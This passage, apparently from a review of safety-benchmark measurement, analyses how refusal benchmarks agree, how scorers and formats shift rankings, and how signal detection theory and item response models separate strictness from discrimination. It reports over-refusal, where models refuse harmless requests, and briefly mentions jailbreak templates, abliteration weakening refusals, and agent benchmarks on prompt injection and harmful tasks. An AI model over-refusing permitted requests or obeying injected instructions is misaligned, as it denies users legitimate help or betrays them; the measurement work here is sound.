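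The paper's lists imply 20 benchmarks and 190 pairs, each coded by whether the two benchmarks share a concept and whether they share a format. The two codes differ in only 35 pairs. Nine of these pair the multiple-choice SG-Bench with a judged refusal benchmark, which has the same concept but a different format, and their weak agreement counts against concept. The other 26 pairs share a format but not a concept. Sixteen of them pair reasoning with comprehension, and because capability benchmarks mostly agree whatever their labels, these pairs count in favour of format. The coefficient for concept would therefore be near zero even if the nine judged benchmarks measured a single refusal trait perfectly. The three-format version leaves more for concept to explain, because it codes multiple-choice and exact-match reasoning tests as different formats, so a shared format can't account for their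 agreement.

Refusal benchmarks scored by LLM judges may agree with one another because they all measure refusal, because they all use LLM judges, or both. The quirks of a single judge probably don't explain the agreement, since HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, SG-Bench and WildGuard each used a different judge. Replacing the default judge for four other benchmarks also left the format result unchanged. But Desai and colleagues limited replies on refusal benchmarks to 200 tokens, so every judge saw mainly the start of each reply, which could have increased the agreement. Adding several multiple-choice refusal tests, or reasoning tests with an LLM judge, would help separate the effect of the format from that of the concept being tested.

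Format can change rankings even when the questions stay the same. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. None tested refusal, but 70 tested sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. GPT-5.2 gave non-sycophantic answers more often than Claude Opus 4.6 in multiple choice (57 per cent against 42 per cent), but less often in open-ended form (60 per cent against 75 per cent). An LLM judge scored the open-ended answers but not the multiple-choice ones, so this reversal is the combined effect of changing the format and the scorer.

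### Swapping the scorer

Campbell and Fiske's design works best when every method measures every trait. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, came closer to this by pairing the prompts from each of five safety benchmarks with the scorer from each, and testing all 25 combinations on 13 open models. Each model replied to each prompt once, and all five scorers rated that reply, so differences between scorers can't come from differences in the replies.

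All five benchmarks take their categories of harm from the usage policies of major AI companies, but their unsafe rates for the same pool of models differed widely. ForbiddenQuestions' own scorer, which counts almost any answer as unsafe, gave a rate of 97 per cent for its prompts. The rate was about 45 per cent with StrongREJECT's scorer, 35 with HarmEval's, 29 with HEx-PHI's and 12 with JailbreakBench's.

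For the typical model, the unsafe rate varied more when the scorer was swapped (standard deviation 0.155) than when the prompts were swapped (0.099). Khan and Hadfield-Menell call this result suggestive because scorers mattered more for only 8 of the 13 models. Swapping the scorer can also change the rates without changing the models' ranking, if the new scorer is equally strict with every model.

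The models' order changed in the middle of the table. Even without the ForbiddenQuestions scorer, one model fine-tuned for finance ranged across nine positions depending on the combination. Google's Gemma 2 was always among the three safest. Two models with refusals weakened by "abliteration", an edit to the model's internals, were always among the four least safe. Including such extreme models makes agreement between benchmarks more likely, so the correlations might be lower for ordinary commercial models.

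Khan and Hadfield-Menell then built a version of the matrix with categories of harm as the traits and benchmarks as the methods. For each category, they compared the average correlation between different benchmarks on that category with the average correlation between that category and others within the same benchmark.

| Category | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
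|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

The left-hand figure should be higher by Campbell and Fiske's criterion, but it was higher for only four of the ten categories, and never by more than 0.03. This isn't necessarily a problem for fraud and malware, because if one tendency governs refusals of both, a fraud score should predict a malware score about as well as it predicts another fraud score. The privacy results are more worrying. Two tests labelled "privacy" rank the models very differently, while privacy scores correlate fairly strongly with scores for unrelated harms in the same benchmark. That pattern suggests a method effect, although the prompts under each label also differ between benchmarks.

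### General capability

Benchmarks might also agree because more capable models score higher on all of them. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) raised this worry about safety benchmarks in general in *Safetywashing*, a term for presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. They combined 12 capability benchmarks into one score for each of 26 chat models, using the first principal component, which explained about 71 per cent of the variance. They then correlated this score with results on safety benchmarks.

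About half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. The correlation was 0.82 for ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge, and 0.81 for TruthfulQA. For comparison, Ren and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.815 between the maths sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests meant to measure much the same thing.

The tests closest to refusal gave different results. Resistance to three kinds of jailbreak on HarmBench prompts had correlations with capability between −0.28 and −0.43, so more capable models did slightly worse. Weak models may again have scored as safe because they were unable to give harmful help. Desai and colleagues also treat refusal as an exception to their finding that benchmarks for several safety concepts, such as ethics and privacy, correlate more strongly with capability than with other benchmarks for the same concept.

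More recent results suggest that the relationship depends on the models and the metric. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) audited four safety benchmarks for *agents*, models that carry out tasks with tools. AgentHarm tests whether an agent completes harmful tasks. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether it obeys malicious instructions hidden in the data it reads, and R-Judge tests how well it labels records of other agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. The researchers tested up to 22 models and measured capability with MMLU and GPQA, two tests of academic knowledge.

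On R-Judge, MMLU scores had a correlation of 0.71 with balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to recognising safe and unsafe records, but only 0.16 with specificity, the share of safe records that a model recognised. Always answering "unsafe" earns 0.690 on F1, the benchmark's headline score, which is more than five of the 21 models with valid results earned.

The three benchmarks with broad coverage also ranked the same 18 models differently. Llama-3.1-8B was the safest on AgentHarm but had the lowest specificity on R-Judge and nearly the lowest score on InjecAgent. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so limited ability may have made this small model look safer.

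Yet Wang and colleagues found one strong sign that benchmarks agree about harmful requests. They ranked 19 models on AgentHarm, on StrongREJECT prompts inside three jailbreak templates, and on capability. After removing the part of each safety ranking that the capability ranking predicted, they found a correlation of 0.72 between the remainders, so differences in academic knowledge alone don't explain the agreement. The estimate is considerably uncertain, with an interval of 0.17 to 0.97 when the researchers resampled developers. LLM graders from OpenAI scored both tests, but using a Gemini grader's refusal rate for AgentHarm lowered the correlation only to 0.67.

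Capability correlated with safety on the jailbreak test at 0.08 among 21 models and 0.34 among 41, so the negative correlations from 2024 don't seem to be a fixed feature of jailbreak tests. Correlations from small groups of models can be especially misleading. An apparent trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64 among seven models, disappeared when the group grew to 18. A quarter of random groups of seven drawn from those 18 had a correlation of 0.5 or stronger, positive or negative.

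### A many-sided concept or poor tests

Desai and colleagues suggest that safety concepts may have several sides, so weak agreement among safety benchmarks doesn't prove that the tests are bad. They compare this to the Apgar score, whose five signs need not correlate. HarmBench and a benchmark of translated prompts could both be good tests of refusal in different circumstances, and averaging their scores would then give an index.

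Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions. Khan and Hadfield-Menell read the prompts that divided the scorers most and found that many were about borderline cases, such as how surveillance cameras can be used to obtain private information. HarmEval's scorer checks whether a reply raises ethical concerns, while JailbreakBench's checks for specific harmful details. A general explanation could reasonably fail the first and pass the second. Refusals that went on to explain the topic were also common. Neither scorer is simply wrong about these replies, but a ranking from one can't replace a ranking from the other.

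The ForbiddenQuestions scorer rated nearly everything unsafe, whichever benchmark supplied the prompts, so it could hardly distinguish the models. The many-sidedness of refusal is a weaker explanation for that result, and it doesn't explain why a multiple-choice refusal test should resemble other multiple-choice tests. To tell whether benchmarks disagree because the concept has several sides or because a test is faulty, developers could first state which replies count as refusals and which requests the concept covers. Two tests that share those definitions should agree, and if they don't, at least one is probably measuring something else.

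## Whether over-refusal is the other end of the same scale

A model that refuses every request gets full marks on a benchmark of harmful requests. XSTest and OR-Bench also test for over-refusal, using harmless requests that sound risky. XSTest has 250 of these and 200 unsafe requests. OR-Bench's difficult subset has 1,319 harmless requests, such as "How can one create a convincing online persona for a harmless prank?", and a separate set has 655 harmful ones.

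If models differ on these tests only in strictness, a stricter model will refuse more requests of every sort, and over-refusal is the top end of the scale that measures refusal of harmful requests. But models might also differ in how well they tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Either way, a developer can make a model refuse more harmful requests by making it refuse more of everything. The disagreement is about whether a model can refuse more harmful requests without also refusing more harmless ones.

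### Threshold and discrimination

Signal detection theory measures each possibility with a separate number. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) describes the theory's basic picture as an observer who reports a signal whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. For refusal, the evidence is how harmful a request appears to the model, and the model refuses if that exceeds its threshold. Harmful requests appear more harmful on average than harmless ones, but the two groups overlap.

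Let H be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and F the share of harmless ones. The function z converts a share into a distance on the normal curve, so that z(50%) = 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½(z(H) + z(F))

*Discrimination*, d′, is the distance between the two groups' averages in standard deviations. The *threshold*, c, is measured from the midpoint between those averages, and a lower c means more refusals. The table applies the formulas to three invented models.

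| Model | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 40% | 1.9 | −0.70 |
| B | 80% | 14.5% | 1.9 | 0.11 |
| C | 95% | 14.5% | 2.7 | −0.29 |

Model A looks safer than model B on a harmful-request benchmark and worse on an over-refusal benchmark, but the two distinguish harmful from harmless requests equally well. Raising A's threshold for refusing would give it B's scores. Model C matches A on harmful requests and B on harmless ones, which neither A nor B could do just by changing its threshold.

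Rearranging the formulas gives z(H) = d′/2 − c and z(F) = −d′/2 − c. A difference in threshold (c) therefore moves the two refusal rates in the same direction, while a difference in discrimination (d′) moves them in opposite directions. If r is the correlation between z(H) and z(F) across models, and threshold and discrimination are uncorrelated, the threshold accounts for a share (1 + r)/2 of the variation. If models differed only along a single strictness scale, r would be 1.

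### Differences between models

Desai and colleagues found that models with higher scores on refusal benchmarks tended to have lower scores on over-refusal benchmarks. The average correlation was −0.42, which is fairly strong considering how poorly the refusal benchmarks agreed with one another. A higher over-refusal score means that a model answered more harmless requests, so the two refusal *rates* correlate at +0.42. If we treat that as r, the threshold would account for about 71 per cent of the variation. This estimate is rough because the correlation compares ranks and averages over many pairs of benchmarks.

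The link was weaker for newer models, at −0.30 compared with −0.51 for those released before October 2024. Newer models may differ more in how well they distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but each group had fewer than 30 models.

The refusal group includes the harmful prompts from the over-refusal benchmarks, so using the same judge for both could exaggerate the link between refusal and over-refusal. A judge that counts borderline replies as refusals would raise both rates. However, switching to another judge changed the correlation only from −0.42 to −0.48. In the eight-benchmark study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, OR-Bench-Hard was also at the opposite end of the refusal strictness factor.

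Desai and colleagues' item-level analysis seems to show that refusal and over-refusal are not two ends of one scale. Giving each model separate positions on a refusal benchmark and an over-refusal benchmark improved the AUC by 0.062, the largest gain for any pairing of concepts. The gain was 0.021 between two refusal benchmarks and 0.010 between two over-refusal benchmarks.

This gain doesn't show that there are two traits, because the shared-trait model could not represent an inverse relation. Suppose a strict model passes 90 per cent of the harmful items and 50 per cent of the harmless ones, while a lenient model does the reverse. If the items are equally difficult, a single shared position would be the same for both models and would predict the same replies from each. Separate positions would predict much better, even though strictness alone explains the difference. Desai and colleagues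 reversed the scores of privacy and unsafe-behaviour benchmarks for this reason when comparing them with capability benchmarks, but they don't report doing so for over-refusal. Repeating the analysis with every item scored 1 for a refusal would settle the question. If the gain then fell to about 0.02, one scale would describe the pair about as well as it describes two refusal benchmarks.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) provide better-matched data in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*. They sent OR-Bench's harmful requests and its difficult harmless ones to 17 open models that accept images. They tested five of the models with reasoning both on and off, which made 22 settings, and a single judge scored all the replies. Without images, z(H) and z(F) correlate at 0.86, so the threshold accounts for over 90 per cent of the variation. The settings are not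 independent, since seven of the models belong to Alibaba's Qwen family, but these models still differ on OR-Bench mostly in how strict they are.

### Changing a model's instructions

Changing a model's instructions also affects its strictness more than its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) tested 13 models with 72 system prompts from eight families. The "answer" family told the model to be directly helpful, the "refuse" family told it to put preventing harm first, and others told it to clarify ambiguous requests or offer safe alternatives. Ten open models received 600 harmful and 250 harmless requests from HarmBench and XSTest.

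The average threshold was 0.55 with the "answer" prompts and 0.30 with the "refuse" prompts, and all 13 models had a lower threshold with the "refuse" prompts. For a model with a d′ of 2.4, which is about average, this difference would raise refusals of harmful requests from 74 to 82 per cent and refusals of harmless ones from 4 to 7 per cent. After allowing for the other factors, the prompt family explained 29 per cent of the remaining variation in threshold but only 8 per cent of the remaining variation in d′.

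More detailed instructions didn't help the models tell the requests apart either. Each family had vague prompts, explicit ones, and explicit ones with a default for uncertain cases. The average threshold fell from 0.51 to 0.44 to 0.36 as detail increased, while d′ stayed between 2.35 and 2.41. Some of the most detailed prompts warned against refusing harmless requests, yet on average the extra detail made models refuse more.

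These values of d′ depend on a narrow definition of refusal. Gupta and Tanwisuth's judge used a separate label for replies that declined a request but offered a safe alternative, and the calculation counted these as non-refusals. A model that handles harmful requests in this way would appear poor at recognising them. One human rater agreed with only 69 per cent of the judge's labels in a sample of 105, and most of the disagreements involved safe alternatives.

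Zhang and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they attached a blank image to each request. Some models refused more with the image and others refused less, but wherever both refusal rates clearly changed, they moved in the same direction.

### Whether the trade-off is fixed

Strictness explains most of the variation in these studies, but not all of it. Three of Zhang and colleagues' settings refused about 90 per cent of the harmful requests:

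| Setting | Harmful refused | Harmless refused |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL, reasoning on | 90.7% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 90.1% | 40.0% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 90.1% | 63.5% |

MiMo refuses harmful requests slightly more often than Muse-Glimmer, but refuses harmless ones only about a third as often. A single strictness scale can't produce this difference, because a stricter model would refuse more of both. This comparison doesn't depend on the assumptions behind d′.

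Gupta and Tanwisuth also found that discrimination varied widely among the ten open models, with d′ ranging from 0.98 for a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 to 3.02 for Gemma 4 31B. Within the Qwen family, it rose from 1.82 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2 to 2.35 for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 and 2.94 for the 35-billion-parameter Qwen 3.6. The Qwen 3.6 model is about half the size of the Qwen 2.5 model, so size alone doesn't explain the improvement. The study also gives d′ for three commercial models, including 4.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.88 for Claude Opus 5.5, but these estimates are based on only 28 to 30 requests and are too uncertain to rank the models.

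A change within one model would be stronger evidence, because different models differ in many ways. The closest evidence comes from five models that Zhang and colleagues tested with reasoning on and off. Turning reasoning on lowered both harmful refusal and over-refusal in all five, but it lowered over-refusal more. The last two columns give the harmful refusal rate expected if reasoning had changed only the threshold.

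| Model | Harmless refused, off → on | Harmful refused, off → on | Expected, equal spread | Expected, harmful requests 1.5 times as spread out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 81.4% → 40.9% | 98.6% → 92.7% | 86% | 93% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 87.4% → 57.6% | 99.2% → 95.8% | 93% | 96% |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL | 43.6% → 22.9% | 93.9% → 90.7% | 83% | 88% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 31.5% → 3.5% | 95.4% → 76.8% | 64% | 79% |
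| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 19.9% → 12.9% | 79.8% → 77.1% | 71% | 74% |

Under the standard formulas, every model still refused more harmful requests than it would have if only its threshold had changed, which suggests that reasoning improved discrimination. But the formulas assume that apparent harm varies as much among harmful requests as among harmless ones. It could easily vary more among harmful requests, which range from blatant to subtle. If its standard deviation were 1.5 times as large for harmful requests, a change of threshold alone would account for the results of both Qwen models and InternVL. MiMo and GLM would each still do about three percentage points better than expected.

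Reasoning therefore offers promising but inconclusive evidence that a developer can reduce over-refusal with little loss of safety. Safe completions may also help, since a partial answer can be both safe and useful. A cleaner test would adjust each version of a model until all versions refused the same share of harmful requests, then compare their over-refusal rates.

Such a test would need harder harmless prompts than XSTest provides. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), recent models wrote refusals to only 0.4 to 2.8 per cent of XSTest's harmless prompts, or about one to seven of the 250. With so few refusals, a single reply can noticeably change d′. The same models refused 15.2 to 45.2 per cent of the prompts in FalseReject, a newer over-refusal benchmark.

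Commercial models' over-refusal scores can include blocks by separate filters. On OR-Bench-Hard, a classifier blocked 17.4 per cent of the prompts sent to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2 per cent, so about three-quarters of the apparent over-refusal came from the classifier.

### Modelling refusal as a propensity

In ordinary item response theory, a higher position on the trait never makes a model more likely to fail. This suits an ability like arithmetic but not strictness, since a model that is too lenient fails harmful items and one that is too strict fails harmless items. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026), a tendency of this kind is a *propensity*, and each item has an interval of acceptable levels. If the interval runs from b₁ to b₂, a model at position θ succeeds with probability

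P = A × σ(a′(θ − b₁)) × σ(a′(b₂ − θ))

The first σ is small when θ is too low, and the second is small when θ is too high. Here r now stands for half the width of the interval, and a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1, which makes the curve steeper for narrow intervals. The factor A = 1/σ(a′r)² makes the probability exactly 1 in the middle of the interval. The probability is close to 0.5 at either end. If b₂ is infinite, having too much of the propensity never causes a failure, and the equation becomes the ordinary two-parameter IRT model.

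One of the paper's examples offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50 per cent chance of $30 and a 1 per cent chance of $500. These are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average, so the middle option is best. The acceptable interval for risk aversion runs from −3 to 1. With a = 1, the formula gives r = 2, a′ = 1.65 and A = 1.08. A model with risk aversion of −1 chooses correctly with probability 1, a model at 1 with probability 0.54 and a model at 2 with probability 0.17. The model at 2 is overly cautious and tends to take the $10, while a model far below −3 would gamble on the $500.

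Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested four propensities in 12 models, using GPT-4.1 to estimate the acceptable interval for each question. They did not test refusal. The closest propensity was *ultracrepidarianism*, the tendency to give opinions on things one doesn't know about, roughly the opposite of abstention. In one item, a journalist asks an economist how an experimental biomedical technology will affect financial markets. In the best reply, the economist admits a lack of expertise and recommends a specialist. The acceptable interval for this item runs from −3 to 2.

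The researchers used system prompts to push each model to seven levels of each propensity, from −3 to +3, then estimated the level from the model's answers. For ultracrepidarianism, the estimates correlated with the instructed levels at 0.89 or more in 11 of the 12 models. This was a fairly easy test, because the instructions and the questions were about the same propensity.

In a harder test, propensities only slightly improved predictions of models' answers on other tasks. The researchers trained a classifier to predict which of 360 questions a model would get right. Half of the questions had no answer in the accompanying text. For models with neutral instructions, adding each question's ultracrepidarianism interval to its ability requirements raised the average AUC from 0.673 to 0.689. On six existing benchmarks, adding intervals for three propensities raised the AUC by 0.019 when the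 classifier had not trained on the benchmark being tested, but by almost nothing when it had.

For refusal, the two-sided model would need both limits only for requests where the best reply is a partial answer, such as the request about igniting a pyrotechnic charge. A plainly harmful request has only a lower limit, because no amount of strictness makes refusing it wrong, and a plainly harmless one has only an upper limit. On a test containing only these two kinds of request, the model amounts to ordinary IRT with the harmless items reversed.

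The two-sided model also gives each language model a single position, which captures how strict it is but not how well it tells harmful requests from harmless ones. Suppose a language model needs a strictness of at least 1 to refuse a subtly harmful request, and at most −1 to answer a harmless request with alarming wording. No position makes success on both likely, but a language model that understands the requests could get both right. A fuller account would combine a propensity for strictness with an ability to recognise harm.

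Anyone building a strictness scale could start from *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026), which provides scoring guides and 8,376 synthetic questions for 28 propensities. These include altruism, conformity and ultracrepidarianism (giving opinions beyond one's knowledge), but not refusal. Each question can show that a model has too much of a propensity or too little, but not both. Plainly harmful and plainly harmless requests would work the same way, since the first can only show that a model is too lenient and the second only that it is too strict. Romero and colleagues have not yet used the battery to measure any model, but they did check whether each question had the intended interval, meaning the range of propensity levels that should lead to a correct answer. GPT-4o wrote each question for a target interval, and GPT-5.1 then estimated the interval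 without seeing the target. The two intervals matched exactly for 30.5 per cent of questions and were within one level of each other at both ends for 83.2 per cent. An error of one level would matter little for a blatant request for a weapon, but it could change the correct response to a borderline request, where strict and lenient models are most likely to differ.

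## Whether refusing one kind of harm predicts refusing another

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether a model that is strict about one kind of harm, such as fraud, tends to be strict about others, such as weapons. In May, Zhang and colleagues concluded that safety is "primarily unidimensional", so models that refuse one category of harm generally refuse the others. In October, Stewart and colleagues concluded that a single dimension can't explain how models respond to HarmBench.

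| | Stewart and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | HarmBench | MultiJail |
| Test-takers | 81 models | 61 configurations of 16 models |
| Prompts | 398 | 315, each in ten languages |
| Scores per prompt | 1 | 10 |
| Average pass rate | 67% | About 91% |
| Copyright prompts | 100 | None |
| Main criterion | Prediction of withheld scores | First eigenvalue compared with the second |

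The results are closer than the conclusions suggest. Most of the disagreement comes from the copyright prompts and the choice of criterion.

### The HarmBench audit

HELM Safety groups four of its five benchmarks under a score for harmfulness: HarmBench, SimpleSafetyTests, Anthropic Red Team and the harmful half of XSTest. Stewart and colleagues wanted to know whether a single tendency to refuse harmful requests explained the results on all four, but three of them were *saturated*. Almost every model passed almost every prompt, with average pass rates between 92 and 94 per cent, so there were too few failures to tell whether models that failed one prompt also tended to fail others. Only HarmBench scores varied enough between models for the analysis.

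HarmBench sorts its prompts by type of request and by category of harm. The types are standard prompts (199), which ask for something harmful directly; contextual prompts (99), which place the request in a longer scenario; and copyright prompts (100), which ask for protected text. The categories are cybercrime (67), misinformation (65), illegal activities (63), chemical or biological harm (56), harassment (25), general harm (22) and copyright (the same 100).

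The researchers hid a random fifth of the scores, fitted several IRT models to the rest and used them to predict the hidden ones. They measured the predictions by *log-loss*, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the actual result, so lower is better. The last column of the table shows log-loss converted to an average (geometric mean) probability.

| Structure | Dimensions | Log-loss | Average probability |
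|---|---|---|---|
| Two-parameter model | 1 | 0.470 | 62.5% |
| Rasch model | 1 | 0.330 | 71.9% |
| Three-parameter model | 1 | 0.322 | 72.5% |
| Any item on any dimension | 2 | 0.287 | 75.1% |
| Any item on any dimension | 3 to 10 | 0.282 to 0.285 | 75.2% to 75.4% |
| One dimension per type of request | 3 | 0.258 | 77.3% |
| One dimension per category of harm | 7 | 0.255 | 77.5% |

The three-parameter model adds a floor to each item, so even the language model least inclined to refuse has some chance of passing. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that HarmBench was the only one of their eight benchmarks where a floor improved the fit as measured by AIC, which is similar to BIC but penalizes extra parameters less. They suggest that lenient judging of some items may explain this.

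The first row of the table is misleading. The Rasch model is a two-parameter model with equal discriminations, so the best two-parameter model must fit the training data at least as well. Yet the published AIC values imply that the two-parameter model fitted worse, with a training log-loss of 0.47 against 0.31 for the Rasch model. The fitting procedure evidently missed the best solution, so the figure of 0.470 is little help in judging whether one dimension is enough. The ten-dimensional model can reproduce anything the two-dimensional model does, yet it fitted the training data no better. The flat results from two to ten dimensions are therefore weak evidence about the number of dimensions.

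Stewart and colleagues sensibly base their conclusion on a different comparison, between the best one-dimensional model (log-loss 0.322) and the model with three types of request (0.258). The three-type model predicted better in all five random splits of the data. Giving the Rasch model three dimensions also reduced its log-loss, from 0.330 to 0.263, so the result doesn't depend on how well the procedure estimated discriminations.

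These figures are also consistent with a strong general tendency. Predicting every result from the overall pass rate of 67 per cent would give a log-loss of about 0.63. The best one-dimensional model achieves about five-sixths of the reduction from 0.63 to 0.258. Some of that reduction comes from differences in difficulty between prompts, not from differences between language models.

### What the copyright prompts contribute

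In the three-type model, the standard and contextual dimensions correlate at 0.785, but copyright correlates with them at only 0.451 and 0.603. Copyright also correlates less with the other categories in the seven-category model. Its correlations with the other six range from 0.34 to 0.64, while the correlations among those six are mostly between 0.65 and 0.85.

Stewart and colleagues attribute the difference to memorisation, in which case a copyright score would depend both on whether a model has memorised the text and on whether it refuses to recite it. The explanation is plausible, but they did not measure memorisation. They could have done so by also asking each model to recite similarly famous public-domain texts. If memorisation is responsible, copyright scores should correlate much better with other refusal scores among models that recite those texts accurately.

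When Stewart and colleagues removed the copyright prompts, separating standard from contextual requests still improved the predictions, but only by 0.015 (from 0.293 to 0.278, where lower is better), compared with 0.064 when copyright was included. The smaller gain appeared in all five new splits, so it is unlikely to be due to how they divided the data. They describe it as residual structure that doesn't by itself establish two constructs.

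But standard and contextual prompts differ in the form of the request, so this rerun doesn't directly test whether models treat fraud and weapons differently. A rough estimate can start from a baseline with two dimensions, one for copyright and one for everything else. The three-type model also separates standard from contextual requests, which lowers log-loss by about 0.01 across the whole benchmark, judging by the rerun. The seven-category model instead separates the non-copyright requests into six kinds of harm. The two models have almost the same log-loss, so separating the harms probably also lowers it by about 0.01. That would raise the average probability of a correct prediction by roughly one percentage point.

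### The MultiJail study

MultiJail's 18 categories include weapons, fraud, hate speech, animal abuse and self-harm, but not copyright. Zhang and colleagues used a *dominance ratio*, the first eigenvalue divided by the second, to test whether one dimension was enough. They planned to treat the benchmark as one-dimensional if the ratio exceeded 3, and it was 7.37.

They also report a Kaiser–Meyer–Olkin (KMO) value of 0.942, out of a maximum of 1. A high value means the variables share enough variance for factor analysis to be worthwhile. It doesn't show that one factor is enough, because a benchmark with two strong factors could also produce a high value.

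Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis on XSafety, using 3,080 prompts in 14 categories. The ratio was only 3.31, and they call the evidence for a single dimension borderline. The lower ratio could reflect more varied prompts, noisier data or both. XSafety covers some rather different behaviour, such as *goal hijacking*, in which an added instruction is meant to divert a model from its original task. The researchers also collected only one reply per prompt, and their simulation of repeated sampling showed how much the noise from single replies can obscure a dominant factor.

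Two further checks support a strong general tendency to refuse on MultiJail, but also give evidence of smaller differences between harms. The first used Yen's Q3, the correlation that remains between two prompts after subtracting what the one-dimensional model predicts. It averaged 0.027 for pairs of prompts in the same category and 0.004 for pairs in different categories, both far below the usual warning level of 0.2.

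For a single pair of prompts, 0.027 is negligible. But small correlations add up when an evaluator averages many prompts. If n prompts have an average residual correlation of r, the reliability of their average is

nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0.023, the difference between the two figures above, 100 prompts would give a reliability of about 0.70. So 100 weapons prompts could reveal a model's fairly consistent tendency to be stricter or more lenient about weapons than its general position predicts, even though no pair of prompts would show it.

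The second check was *Kendall's W*, which measures how similarly the configurations rank the categories by how hard they are to refuse. It ranges from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, and was 0.465 here. This implies an average correlation of about 0.46 between the rankings of any two configurations. Zhang and colleagues cite the differences between rankings as a sign that uniformly high refusal rates did not create the dominant factor.

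The variety in how configurations rank the categories is hard to reconcile with a strict one-trait account. If one trait governed every refusal and all prompts discriminated equally well, the configurations should rank the categories almost identically, because each category's score averages well over a thousand replies. Instead, the ranks of fraud, animal abuse and bullying each spanned ten of the 18 places, even among the middle half of configurations. Rankings were more consistent for requests for personal information, which nearly every configuration refused most often. However, rankings exaggerate small differences, and the categories' average refusal rates all lay between 86.5 and 97.8 per cent.

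### A dominant factor and extra dimensions in the same data

The dominance ratio measures how much larger the first factor is than the second, and held-out prediction measures whether the additional factors contain useful information. A dataset can easily pass both tests, and HarmBench probably would.

The three types of request in the HarmBench audit have this correlation table:

| | Standard | Contextual | Copyright |
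|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | 0.785 | 0.451 |
| Contextual | 0.785 | 1 | 0.603 |
| Copyright | 0.451 | 0.603 | 1 |

Its eigenvalues are 2.24, 0.57 and 0.19. The first is 3.9 times the second, so the three types would count as one-dimensional by the rule that Zhang and colleagues used. For the seven categories, the ratio of the first eigenvalue to the second would be about 8, slightly higher than MultiJail's 7.37, if copyright correlated at 0.5 with each of the others and the others correlated at 0.75 with one another. Those correlations are about the middle of the ranges in the audit. Yet the seven-category model predicted withheld scores better than any one-dimensional model did.

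This comparison slightly favors HarmBench, because IRT removes much of the noise when estimating how the underlying dimensions correlate. Eigenvalues calculated from individual prompts would give a lower ratio. Zhang and colleagues describe a factor analysis of the binary response matrix but don't specify whether its columns were single prompts or whole categories. Averaging prompts into categories also removes noise and raises the ratio.

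Questionnaires for people often show the same combination of a general factor and narrower ones. *The preliminary measurement properties of the person-centred community care inventory (PERCCI)* analyses 18 questions about care services. The first eigenvalue was 8.6 times the second, but a model with three correlated factors also fitted the answers well. In a bifactor model, the general factor accounted for 76 per cent of the shared variance. The questionnaire could reasonably produce both an overall score and three subscores.

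A dominant general factor can also account poorly for one group of items. *Defeat, Entrapment, and Hopelessness*, a study of constructs related to suicide, reports that the general factor accounted for 82 per cent of the shared variance in 52 questions. The questions least related to that factor all came from the hopelessness questionnaire. In HarmBench, a general refusal factor may account similarly poorly for the copyright items.

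Neither criterion is a good way to count traits. *Validation of the Weight Bias Internalization Scale* applies the same threshold of 3 to a questionnaire for Chinese schoolchildren, but warns that such rules can be inaccurate or subjective and recommends parallel analysis as well. Stewart and colleagues made a similar comparison with random data, and several HarmBench eigenvalues exceeded the random ones. This only suggests that there are several traits, because pass/fail items of very different difficulty can produce extra eigenvalues even when they all measure a single trait.

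Held-out prediction tends to err in the other direction, toward too many dimensions. In simulations reported in *Regularized Joint Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Latent Space Item Response Models*, cross-validation usually chose the right number, but when it was wrong, it always chose too many. In an extreme example from capability benchmarks, *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) compared statistical models with up to 256 dimensions by how well they predicted the answers of language models from developers left out of the fitting. The largest number of dimensions available gave the best predictions in five of ten tests, though the benchmarks almost certainly don't measure 256 separate abilities.

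A good fit to a one-dimensional model doesn't prove that refusal is a single trait either. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) fitted such a model to the replies of 77 language models on all 400 HarmBench prompts, including those on copyright. The estimated positions ranked the language models almost exactly as their pass rates did. This would probably happen however many traits were involved, because a position in a one-dimensional model is roughly a weighted pass rate. Just 17 randomly chosen prompts also ranked unseen language models much as the full benchmark did, with a correlation of 0.92. That suggests a strong general component, though the paper cautions that safety may not be a single trait.

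### Whether the choice of models explains the difference

The pass rates in the two studies were very different, partly because the HarmBench audit used a stricter scoring rule. MultiJail's 18 categories averaged 91 per cent, just below the 92 to 94 per cent on the benchmarks that Stewart and colleagues considered saturated. MultiJail still provides more information than those benchmarks, because each configuration gave about 31,500 replies.

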